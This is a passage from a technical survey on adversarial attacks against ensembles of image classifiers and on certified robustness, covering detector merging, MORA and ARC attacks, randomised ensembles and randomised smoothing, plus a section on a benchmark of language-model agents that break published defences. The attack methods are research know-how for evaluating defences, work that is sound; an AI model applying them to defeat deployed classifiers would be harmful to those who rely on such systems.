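Later work has looked for better ways to merge detectors than rejecting every image that any one of them flags. *Unity is strength* (2021) combines the scores of three detectors that examine a network's hidden features, and reports better detection than its competitors in most benchmark settings. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) derives a merging rule that needs no training data. The rule is designed for settings where the attacker has several attacks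 available and the defender has a ready-made detector for each.

Suppose detector k gives an image a probability q_k of being adversarial. The rule chooses the merged probability q that minimises the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between any detector's answer and q:

minimise over q: max over k of D(q_k, q)

The solution is a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities, with weights recalculated for each image. Since there are only two outcomes, adversarial or clean, the highest and lowest probabilities determine the result. If one detector gives 0.99 and three give 0.1, a plain average is 0.32, but the merged probability is 0.58. One high probability can outweigh several low ones, which is desirable if each detector recognises only one kind of attack.

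Granese and colleagues merged four small detectors on CIFAR-10, each trained on PGD examples made with a different loss function. They attacked every image in up to 13 ways and counted a detection only if the detector flagged every successful version. Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), normally the chance that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 100, while guessing scores 50 against a single attack and can score less under the all-versions rule.

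The paper's main experiments assume that the attacker knows nothing about the defence. An appendix does include adaptive attacks, which target the classifier and all four detectors together. These are the AUROC scores under ℓ∞ attack:

| Budget | Static attack | Adaptive, low weight on detectors | Adaptive, high weight on detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 (8/255) | 82.3 | 40.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.25 | 95.9 | 36.5 | 65.4 |

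The adaptive attack removes most of the benefit, and as with the transformation ensembles, a poorly chosen setting would have hidden much of the loss. Granese and colleagues then retrained the four detectors on adaptive examples. At a budget of 0.25, the merged detector scored 54.6 and the best single detector scored 36.2. Merging still helped, but the system would have to reject 73% of clean images to catch 95% of the attacks. They suggest that a defender could keep adding detectors until attacking them all becomes impractical, and leave this for future work.

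*Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends making detector tests credible by attacking the detector directly, checking that perturbations stay within the limit, and reporting how often the attack succeeds. The best result for a combined detector under direct attack comes from *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which combines two measures of inconsistency between a network's layers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy was 33.7% with both measures and about 17% with either one alone.

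Here the combination is twice as robust as its parts, although it still fails on two thirds of images. The 33.7% may also be too high, because it comes from a specialised version of PGD. At a looser threshold, which rejects half of all clean images, the combined detector scored 80.8% under that attack but only 68.5% under PGD run on the whole system. Attacks aimed at only one of the two measures left it at 72% to 73%, so targeting the merged score directly lowered the result by about four more points.

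## Adaptive attacks on classifier ensembles

Even white-box tests can overstate an ensemble's robustness, because merging several networks can spoil the gradients that the attack follows. Attacks that account for the merging step have lowered several published robustness scores, some to zero. They have had much less effect on ensembles whose members were adversarially trained.

### How merging misleads an attack

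Suppose an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, and an attacker runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss of that average. If there are two classes and the members' raw scores are equally sensitive to the image, the size of each member's contribution to the attack's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the member gives to the correct class. This product is 0.24 when p is 0.6, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999.

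If three members give the correct class probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.6, the third accounts for more than 99% of the gradient that the attack follows. But even if the attack drives the third member's probability to zero, the average stays at 0.67 and the ensemble still classifies the input correctly. The attacker needs to move one of the two confident members, which contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Such members are called saturated, and they mask gradients in the same way as the single network with very large raw scores described earlier.

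Diversity training adds a second difficulty, since gradients that point in different directions can largely cancel when the attack adds them up.

A third problem arises when the attack merges the members' outputs by a different rule from the defence. Take two members and three classes, with an attacked picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A, raw scores | 5 | 0 | 0 |
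| Member B, raw scores | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Average raw score | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Member A, probabilities | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Member B, probabilities | 0.002 | 0.730 | 0.268 |
| Average probability | 0.494 | 0.368 | 0.138 |

Averaging the raw scores (logits) gives "dog", while averaging the probabilities gives "cat". If the defence averages probabilities and the attack averages raw scores, the attack will count this picture as a success even though the defence still classifies it correctly. The evaluation then records the picture as robust, although a few more steps in the right direction might have fooled the ensemble. The two rules always agree when there are two equally weighted members and two classes, so a test in that setting would not reveal the mismatch.

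### MORA

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) designed MORA (model-reweighing attack) to deal with these problems. At every step, it gives each member a weight λ, which measures how much the ensemble's margin would change if that member's margin changed slightly. A margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Once a member gives a wrong answer, its weight drops to zero and the attack stops targeting it.

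The weights depend on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs. If it averages raw scores, every member that is still right gets the same weight. If it averages probabilities and there are two classes, a member's weight is proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the correct class. A member at 0.6 therefore gets about 24 times the weight of one at 0.99, while a member at 0.4 gets none because it is already wrong. If the ensemble votes, MORA uses a softened version of the vote that multiplies each member's raw scores by ten before converting them to probabilities.

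The attack then maximises

CE( β · norm(Σ λ_m z_m) + (1 − β) · norm(z_E), y )

where z_m are the raw scores of member m, z_E is the merged output of the ensemble, and β sets the balance between the two. The function norm divides a set of scores by its own margin for as long as the correct class leads. This counters saturation. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has a factor of about 0.000000002 when the margin is 20, and 0.27 after the division has brought the margin down to 1.

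The full version of the attack aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn and uses up to 1,400 steps per image, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 ensembles of ResNet-20 networks. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 for ensembles that average probabilities:

| Defence | Members | Originally reported | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
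|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 29.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| ADP | 8 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| GAL | 3 | 19.5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GAL | 8 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 47.4 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 25.3 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 55.6 |
| TRS | 3 | 19.7 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| TRS | 8 | 23.6 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 15.6 |

For TRS, the "originally reported" figure is a reproduction. The drop from the first column of accuracies to the last overstates what MORA adds, because AutoAttack alone causes most of that drop. Across all 12 ensembles of this kind, including those with five members, accuracy under MORA is on average 3.0 points lower than under AutoAttack. The largest difference is 10.0 points, for GAL with eight members.

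When the same ensembles vote, AutoAttack overstates their accuracy by 4.8 points on average relative to MORA, but the difference is only 0.1 points when they average raw scores. AutoAttack therefore works well against diverse members, and its error comes mainly from the conversion of scores to probabilities or votes before merging.

Averaging raw scores was also usually the most robust rule once Yu and colleagues had attacked it properly. Eight DVERGE members kept 60.5% accuracy with raw scores, 55.6% with probabilities and 46.1% with votes. Voting's low result is surprising, because an attacker must fool about half of the members to win a vote, whereas fooling three of the eight was enough to defeat averaged probabilities and fooling two was enough to defeat averaged raw scores. Voting did better than summing raw scores in tests by Devvrit and colleagues, but their members came from three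 kinds of adversarial training and differed in robustness. The best rule evidently depends on the members.

In the table, an eight-member DVERGE ensemble keeps more than half of its accuracy without adversarial training, though only at a third of the usual budget. At a budget of 0.02, most of the ensembles fell to zero or nearly zero. The TRS rows come from retrained ensembles because the original networks were not available, and they are a poor guide to the originals. The retrained ensembles had a clean accuracy of about 70%, against 86.7% in *TRS*, and even plain PGD reduced the three-member version to 14.0%, compared with 50.2% for the original.

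MORA made little difference for adversarially trained ensembles. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, an ensemble of three adversarially trained DVERGE members that averaged their probabilities scored 42.70% under AutoAttack and 42.65% under MORA. Adding members reduced robustness. An ensemble of eight scored 39.4% under MORA, although its clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher. When members voted, the weaker attacks still overestimated robustness. The three-member ensemble then scored 55.4% under PGD, 40.0% under AutoAttack and 38.2% under MORA.

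### How ADP's accuracy fell to zero

An attack can also fail because it stops too early, as the tests in *TRS* showed for ADP. Tramèr and colleagues had already re-examined ADP in 2020. Its developers had tested it with many attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Several of the attacks were close variants of PGD, so if one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

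Two oddities in the published results suggested a problem. ADP appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.02 (30.4% against 27.8%), which is implausible for a method that never trains on adversarial examples. PGD was also less effective than an older attack that differs only in starting at the original image instead of a random point nearby.

Both attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum perturbation. Ten steps are just enough to move a pixel value from the original image to the edge of the allowed range. From a random starting point, the value may need to change by up to twice as much, so the attack could run out of steps before reaching the edge. This probably explains why the random start made PGD weaker.

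Tramèr and colleagues used the released networks and changed one thing at a time:

| Attack on ADP at a budget of 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Followed by the Brendel and Bethge attack | 5% |
| The same, with several attempts | 0% |

The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that already fools the classifier, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It found adversarial examples for images on which further PGD steps had stopped helping. Nothing in the final attack was specific to ADP, and the first change alone removed almost half of the reported accuracy.

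The same study covers two more ensembles. One assigns a binary code to every class and trains each network to predict one digit, so the ensemble can correct a few wrong digits. Its implementation converted scores to probabilities and took logarithms twice, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations and repeated the attack with several targets and starting points, which cut the ensemble's accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5% at a budget of 0.031.

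The other ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues began with PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities, although they knew that EMPIR votes instead of averaging. Such a mismatch can hide an ensemble's weakness, but not when all its members are weak. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation bound of 0.031, so they did not need a better one.

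### The case for choosing a member at random

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each query instead of merging the members' outputs. The attacker may know every member and its probability of being picked, but must choose a perturbation before the pick. The theoretical case for this defence comes from modelling attack and defence as a game.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* gives an example in which half of the inputs have the label −1 and lie at the point 0. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between the points −1 and 1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −½, and another only to the right of ½. Each misclassifies a quarter of the inputs before an attack and all of them after it.

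Suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose between the two classifiers. An input at 0 can move left, which fools only the first classifier, or right, which fools only the second, so either move succeeds half the time. Inputs with the label +1 can still move to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. The overall error rate is therefore ¾ instead of 1. If the defender knew that the attacker always moved inputs from 0 to the right, using the first classifier every time would lower the error to ½. If the attacker also tosses a coin to choose the direction, the defender can no longer do this, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

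The example shows that mixing these two classifiers is better than using either alone, but not that mixing is the best defence, since a classifier that always answers −1 would be wrong only half the time.

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result for two classes. They show that if the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, such as a fixed amount for each input moved, no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack can be the best responses to each other. They also prove that, under this assumption, for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture has a strictly lower adversarial risk. The mixture combines that classifier with a second one that responds optimally to the best attack on the first. An attack on one tends to fail on the other, and the mixture's weights limit how often each kind of attack succeeds.

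This theorem does not quantify the improvement, and it requires an exact best response, which a trained network can only approximate. Its attacker does not randomise, whereas the 2021 paper on mixed equilibria allows both sides to randomise and removes the penalty on attacks. That paper proves that the lowest risk the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can force without knowing which classifier is in use. The best randomised classifier is therefore at least as robust as the best deterministic one, but it may be no better. If the classes are far enough apart, some deterministic classifier is optimal.

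Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a method called boosted adversarial training. The first network is trained with ordinary adversarial training, and the second with standard training on adversarial examples made against the first. For each query, the defence uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%.

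### Attacks on randomised ensembles

Pinot and colleagues tried to use an adaptive attack. They knew the exact probability of choosing each network, so they did not need to estimate it by sampling, and they ran PGD on the weighted average of the two networks' raw scores. However, raw scores have no upper limit. In the two-member example above, raising member B's score for "dog" from 6 to 12 widens the lead of "dog" in the average from 0.5 to 3.5, but a randomised ensemble makes no more errors, because member B was already wrong and member A still answers "cat".

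Zhang and colleagues, who developed MRBoost, tested a closer match to the defence. Their attack averages the networks' probabilities and maximises

−log( w · p₁(y) + (1 − w) · p₂(y) )

where w is the probability of choosing the first network, and p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct class. Since no probability can exceed 1, extra pressure on a network that is already wrong gains almost nothing. On a nine-layer network for CIFAR-10, the results were as follows:

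| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomised pair, unaltered images | 79.08% |
| Randomised pair, attack on averaged raw scores | 60.72% |
| Randomised pair, attack on the first network only | 54.60% |
| Randomised pair, attack on averaged probabilities | 37.37% |
| One adversarially trained network, PGD | 45.08% |

The matched attack lowered accuracy by 23 points, to well below that of a single adversarially trained network. The third row could have served as a warning, because an attack that ignored the second network did more damage than the one meant to target both.

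Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a deeper flaw in attacks on the members' average loss. Suppose two linear classifiers have weight vectors at right angles, and an image lies 0.8ε from each decision boundary, where ε is the ℓ2 budget. Moving the image straight towards either boundary fools one classifier and makes the ensemble wrong half the time. The gradient of the average loss points halfway between the two directions. Following it brings the image only 0.71ε closer to each boundary, so it crosses neither and the image appears safe. If the weight vectors point in opposite directions, the gradients can cancel and the attack may not move the image at all.

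They call an attack consistent if, for any image that all members classify correctly, it finds an allowed perturbation that fools at least one member whenever one exists. They prove that PGD on the average loss is not consistent, even for linear classifiers. More computation doesn't fix this. In one test, using ten random restarts found perturbations with a higher average loss, yet accuracy under attack rose from 61.1% to 63.0%.

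Their own attack, ARC, works on one member at a time:

1. Rank the members by how likely the defence is to choose them.
2. For the first member, estimate the direction of the nearest decision boundary by treating the network as linear around the current image.
3. Add just enough movement in that direction to fool the member, if the budget allows it, and rescale the total perturbation to fit.
4. Keep the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.
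5. Move to the next member, and repeat the whole cycle in small steps.

Step 4 measures the quantity the attacker cares about instead of a substitute loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for two-class linear classifiers, and they test it on pairs of networks trained with boosted adversarial training. The accuracies below are percentages under ℓ∞ attack, with a radius of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

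| Dataset and network | One robust network, PGD | Randomised pair, PGD on average loss | Randomised pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

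In every row, the pair at first seems to beat the single network by about 10 to 15 points, but then falls below it. The two kinds of model were tested with different attacks, but Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran ARC with different probabilities of choosing each network. The defence was always most robust when it used only the adversarially trained network.

A rough calculation shows that the 61.1% was implausible. In these tests, the defence used the robust ResNet-20 about 90% of the time, and that network withstands PGD on 45.7% of images. Suppose that an attacker can fool the second network on any image, as is usual for networks without adversarial training. On images where the ResNet-20 withstands the attack, the attacker fools the second network, and the ensemble is right 90% of the time. On the remaining images, the attacker fools the ResNet-20, and the ensemble is right at most 10% of the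 time. The ensemble's overall accuracy therefore cannot exceed 46.5%. If the perturbations that fool the ResNet-20 always fool the second network too, the accuracy is 41.1%, close to what ARC found.

ARC also lowered the accuracy of ensembles trained for diversity. Each of three DVERGE networks withstood about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others. Choosing among them at random gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD on the average loss at 8/255, about the same as one adversarially trained network. ARC reduced the accuracy to 14.9%.

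### What remains of the case for randomness

These attacks are consistent with the theorems, which guarantee only that some mixture does at least as well as a deterministic classifier. A mixture is also at least as robust as its members are on average, because a single perturbation cannot do more harm than the worst perturbations chosen separately for each member.

It is harder for a mixture to be more robust than its best member. If two members are equally robust and equally likely to be chosen, the gains and losses from mixing cancel out on images where an attacker can fool only one of them. The whole benefit comes from images where the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same perturbation, and the improvement over a single member is half the share of such images. Boosted adversarial training creates few of them because its second network has little robustness of its own.

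The mixed-equilibria paper uses a more suitable method, which trains all the members on adversarial examples made against the current mixture and adjusts the probability of choosing each member as training proceeds. With ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixtures were a little over one point more robust than a single adversarially trained network, with no further loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two members and twelve times as long with four. The researchers tested the mixtures with a version of Auto-PGD adapted to randomised classifiers, not with an attack like ARC, so the true gain may be smaller.

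The most practical argument for randomised ensembles is that they take no more computation per query than a single network, because they run only one member each time. An ordinary ensemble has to run all its members. But the protection weakens if an attacker can try again. A perturbation that fools one of two equally likely members has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

A deterministic classifier may also provide some of the benefit of randomness. Pinot and colleagues point out that a classifier that adds random noise to its input amounts to a mixture of infinitely many classifiers. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a defender can replace such a classifier with a deterministic one that uses a large enough set of noise samples, drawn once and then fixed, and that with high probability the two will have closely related adversarial losses. The paper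 argues that a system making critical decisions should always give the same answer to the same input.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A 2024 defence combined noise with an unusual form of ensemble. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble everything everywhere" gets its members from a single network. It copies the image at several resolutions, adds noise to each copy, and passes the stack through the network. Small linear classifiers attached to several layers each give their own scores, and a combiner called CrossMax merges them:

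1. For each layer, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class stands at zero.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, return the third-highest of the resulting scores.

These steps are meant to stop one layer with extreme scores from dominating the result. They also make the output depend on only a few of the layers' scores for any given image. Which scores matter can change abruptly as the image changes, so the gradient at one point is little help in predicting the output a short distance away.

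The defence reportedly reached 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 without adversarial training. It had passed AutoAttack, and attacks with no limit on perturbation size produced images that looked like the target class. Many researchers regard such interpretable gradients as a sign of real robustness.

Later that year, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked it (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024). They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. They then tested the original evaluation by retraining the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness.

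Their main step was to replace CrossMax with a plain average while searching for perturbations, and then to test the results on the real defence. They added the other measures one after another. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Search with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
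| Gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second attack based on Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the final figure is about what random guessing would give. Using a combiner different from the defence's helped this attack, although it had hurt the attack on Pinot and colleagues' pair. An attacker needs a search surface that is smooth and rises where the real defence fails, and matching the defence exactly does not always make the surface smooth.

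The test used 100 images, and the results varied by about two points between runs, far too little for the original claim to hold. It did not cover the larger adversarially trained models for which the defence's developers had reported even higher accuracy, because the developers had released neither those models nor their training code.

The first version of the re-evaluation contained a serious error of its own, which Fort discovered. The evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's perturbation from the previous attack's result instead of from the original image, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the budget. For the corrected version, the researchers saved the adversarial images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

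### AI agents as attackers

Re-evaluations like these take expert time, and most defences never get one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how far language-model agents could automate them. Each agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce images that defeat it.

The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. The agent that did best on the real code defeated 21% of those defences and 54% of the exercises. Another agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defeated only 13% of the real defences but 75% of the exercises. For defences that already had published attacks, giving the agents the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve their results.

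The benchmark covers defences of all kinds, so its scores do not measure the weakness of ensembles specifically. Carlini and colleagues also caution that defeating one implementation does not prove that the underlying method fails, since they may have run some defences with poor settings. The results date from March 2025 and probably understate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

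## Certified robustness of ensembles

Robust accuracy measured with an attack can fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no perturbation of a given input within a stated radius changes the classifier's answer. The proof holds regardless of how the attacker searches or how much they know about the defence. Certified accuracy at radius r is the percentage of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a certificate of at least r. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under the strongest known attack.

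Pooling classifiers usually raises certified accuracy by a few points. Gradient masking cannot inflate this gain, because the certificates described here use no gradients. But the certified radii are small, and the computation required grows with the number of classifiers.

### Randomised smoothing

The leading method for large networks is randomised smoothing. Unlike a randomised ensemble, it randomises the input, classifying many noisy copies and returning the majority answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large a radius around the input the majority answer is guaranteed to hold within.

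1. Make 100 copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and note the most common answer.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that answer.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the answer's true share, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the answer with the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

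Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 in 90% of cases. If σ is 0.5 and at least 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat", no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.64 can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

The proof is based on the worst possible classifier. Moving the image by δ moves its cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. Among all classifiers that answer "cat" on 90% of the old cloud, the one that answers "cat" least often on the new cloud is linear, with a decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of "cat" answers falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ). For σ = 0.5, this is 68% when ‖δ‖ is 0.4 and 50% when ‖δ‖ is 0.64. Any real network with the same 90% share on the old cloud does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues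 also proved that the shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

Sampling leaves up to a one-in-a-thousand chance that a certificate is wrong. It also caps the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only 0.99993 and R is 3.81σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. More noise raises the cap but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

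### Merging first, then smoothing

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the certificate depends on the classifier only through these shares. An ensemble can therefore replace the single network without changing the proof, as long as it merges its members' outputs before the smoothing step counts the answers.

Combining certificates that members have already issued is riskier. A cascade, for example, tries its members in order and returns the first certified answer. Suppose member A cannot certify its answer for a picture, but member B certifies "cat". After a small perturbation, member A might certify "dog", and the cascade would return "dog" even though member B's certificate still holds. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that such cascades issue unsound certificates for this kind of reason.

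Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why merging first enlarges the radius. The margin between the raw scores of the correct class and a rival varies from one noisy copy to the next. Averaging the raw scores of k similar members leaves the mean margin unchanged but multiplies its variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between two members' responses to the same noise. As k grows, this factor approaches ζ, so the members' similarity limits the benefit.

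Suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.5, and one member's margin is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The member is right on 84% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.50 if sampling error is ignored. If ζ is 0.5, averaging ten members reduces the variance to 0.55. The ensemble is then right on 91% of copies, and the radius grows to 0.67. With three members the radius would be 0.61, and with an unlimited number it would be 0.71. Where the mean margin is negative, averaging makes the ensemble wrong on more of the noisy copies.

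Using more noisy copies does not have the same effect as using more members, because it makes the estimate of the share more precise without raising the share itself. In one example, Horváth and colleagues calculated that going from one network to 50 would increase the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many copies would increase it by 28%.

Their tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images support this. The table shows the percentage certified accuracy of ResNet-110 networks with σ = 0.5. Noise training adds Gaussian noise to the training images. Consistency training also rewards stable outputs across noisy copies of an image, and SmoothAdv combines noise with adversarial training.

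| Training | Members | Noisy copies | Radius 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 100,000 | 54.2 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
| Noise | 1 | 1,000,000 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Noise | 10 | 100,000 | 60.4 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| Consistency | 1 | 100,000 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 22.4 |
| Consistency | 10 | 100,000 | 59.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 26.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 100,000 | 47.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 |
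| SmoothAdv | 10 | 100,000 | 48.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 30.4 |

The methods in the second and third rows use the same amount of computation, and the ensemble performs far better. But ensembling helps less when the members are better trained. It raised the average certified radius by 21% with noise training, 7% with consistency training and 3% with SmoothAdv.

Horváth and colleagues also compare ensembles with a larger single network, which few of the studies of adversarially trained ensembles did. With noise training, three ResNet-20 networks had a larger average certified radius than one ResNet-110, although together they had only 47% of its parameters. With consistency training, it took five ResNet-20 networks, with 79% of the parameters, to beat the ResNet-110, and they led by only 0.001 at two of the three noise levels (0.547 against 0.546, and 0.779 against 0.778). The ResNet-110 is also a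 weak benchmark, because with noise training it did little better than a single ResNet-20 at the lowest noise level and slightly worse at the highest.

### Diverse gradients and large margins

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, ask when an ensemble is certifiably more robust than its members. Here a member's margin is the probability it gives to the correct class minus the probability it gives to a particular wrong class. If the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, it withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to r whenever, for each wrong class,

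‖average gradient of the margins‖ ≤ (average margin) / r − βr

where β limits how quickly the members' gradients change, as in *TRS*. This condition is sufficient. The same inequality with +βr in place of −βr is necessary.

When β is close to zero, the guaranteed radius is the average margin divided by the length of the average gradient. Suppose two members each have a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1. The radius is 0.6 if the gradients are identical, but 0.85 if they are perpendicular, because their average then has length 0.71. The ensemble therefore benefits from large margins and from gradients that partly cancel. Cancelling gradients can mislead an ordinary attack, but here the limit on curvature ensures that the margin actually falls slowly.

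Yang and colleagues conclude that two smooth members form a more robust ensemble unless their gradients are nearly parallel. This depends on how smooth the members are, and randomised smoothing guarantees only that the smoothness constant β is at most 2/σ². With that value, their formula guarantees an improvement from perpendicular gradients only if the members' own radius is below about 0.29σ, or 0.15 when σ is 0.5. Real members may be much smoother than this, but the theorem does not account for gains at radii of 1 or 2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition becomes coarse at large radii, and they compute their certificates by sampling.

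They use the theorem to design diversity-regularised training, or DRT. For each pair of members that both classify a noisy training image correctly, DRT penalises the length of the sum of their margin gradients and rewards large margins. These are the certified accuracies, in per cent, for single networks and for ensembles of three that average their members' probabilities:

| Dataset and training | Model | Radius 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
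|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | Single | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| | Ensemble | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| | Ensemble with DRT | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | Single | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| | Ensemble | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| | Ensemble with DRT | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | Single | 54.6 | 49.0 | 43.8 | 37.2 | 27.0 |
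| | Ensemble | 55.2 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 38.6 | 28.2 |
| | Ensemble with DRT | 49.8 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 30.4 |

Yang and colleagues call the gains from an ordinary ensemble negligible, usually under two points. That fits the ImageNet results, but with noise training on CIFAR-10 the gain is about six points at radii 0.5 and 1, which agrees with the results of Horváth and colleagues.

DRT adds several more points on CIFAR-10, especially at large radii. On ImageNet, it raises accuracy at radius 2 but lowers it at radii 0 and 0.5. A single network trained with another method, MACER, reached 57.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, higher than any ensemble in the study.

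It is unclear how much of DRT's gain comes from diversity. Its gradient penalty also shrinks each member's gradient, and in the experiments with *TRS*, smoothness accounted for nearly all of the white-box gain. At large radii, versions of ADP and GAL adapted to randomized smoothing had certified accuracy 6 to 10 points lower than DRT's.

### The cost of a certificate

Certifying one image with a ten-member ensemble takes about a million forward passes. On one graphics card, Horváth and colleagues took 4.1 hours to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images with a single ResNet-110 and 41.2 hours with an ensemble of ten, or about five minutes per image for the ensemble. On two cards, ImageNet certification took 8.75 hours with one ResNet-50 and 26.2 hours with three. Training time also multiplies with the number of members, and a single SmoothAdv ResNet-110 took between 27 and 103 hours to train, depending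 on the settings.

A defender who chooses the target radius in advance can save time in two ways. They can start with 100 noisy copies of the input and move on to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only while the result remains uncertain. They can also skip the remaining ensemble members whenever the first five agree. Together, these methods made certification of ten consistency-trained networks 67 times faster at radius 0.25 and 12 times faster at radius 1.5, without lowering certified accuracy.

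The ensemble then takes less time than a single network does under the standard procedure. But a single network can use the first shortcut too. At radius 0.25, the 500 images would take about 37 minutes with the ensemble and seven with the single network, so the ensemble still takes about five times as long.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

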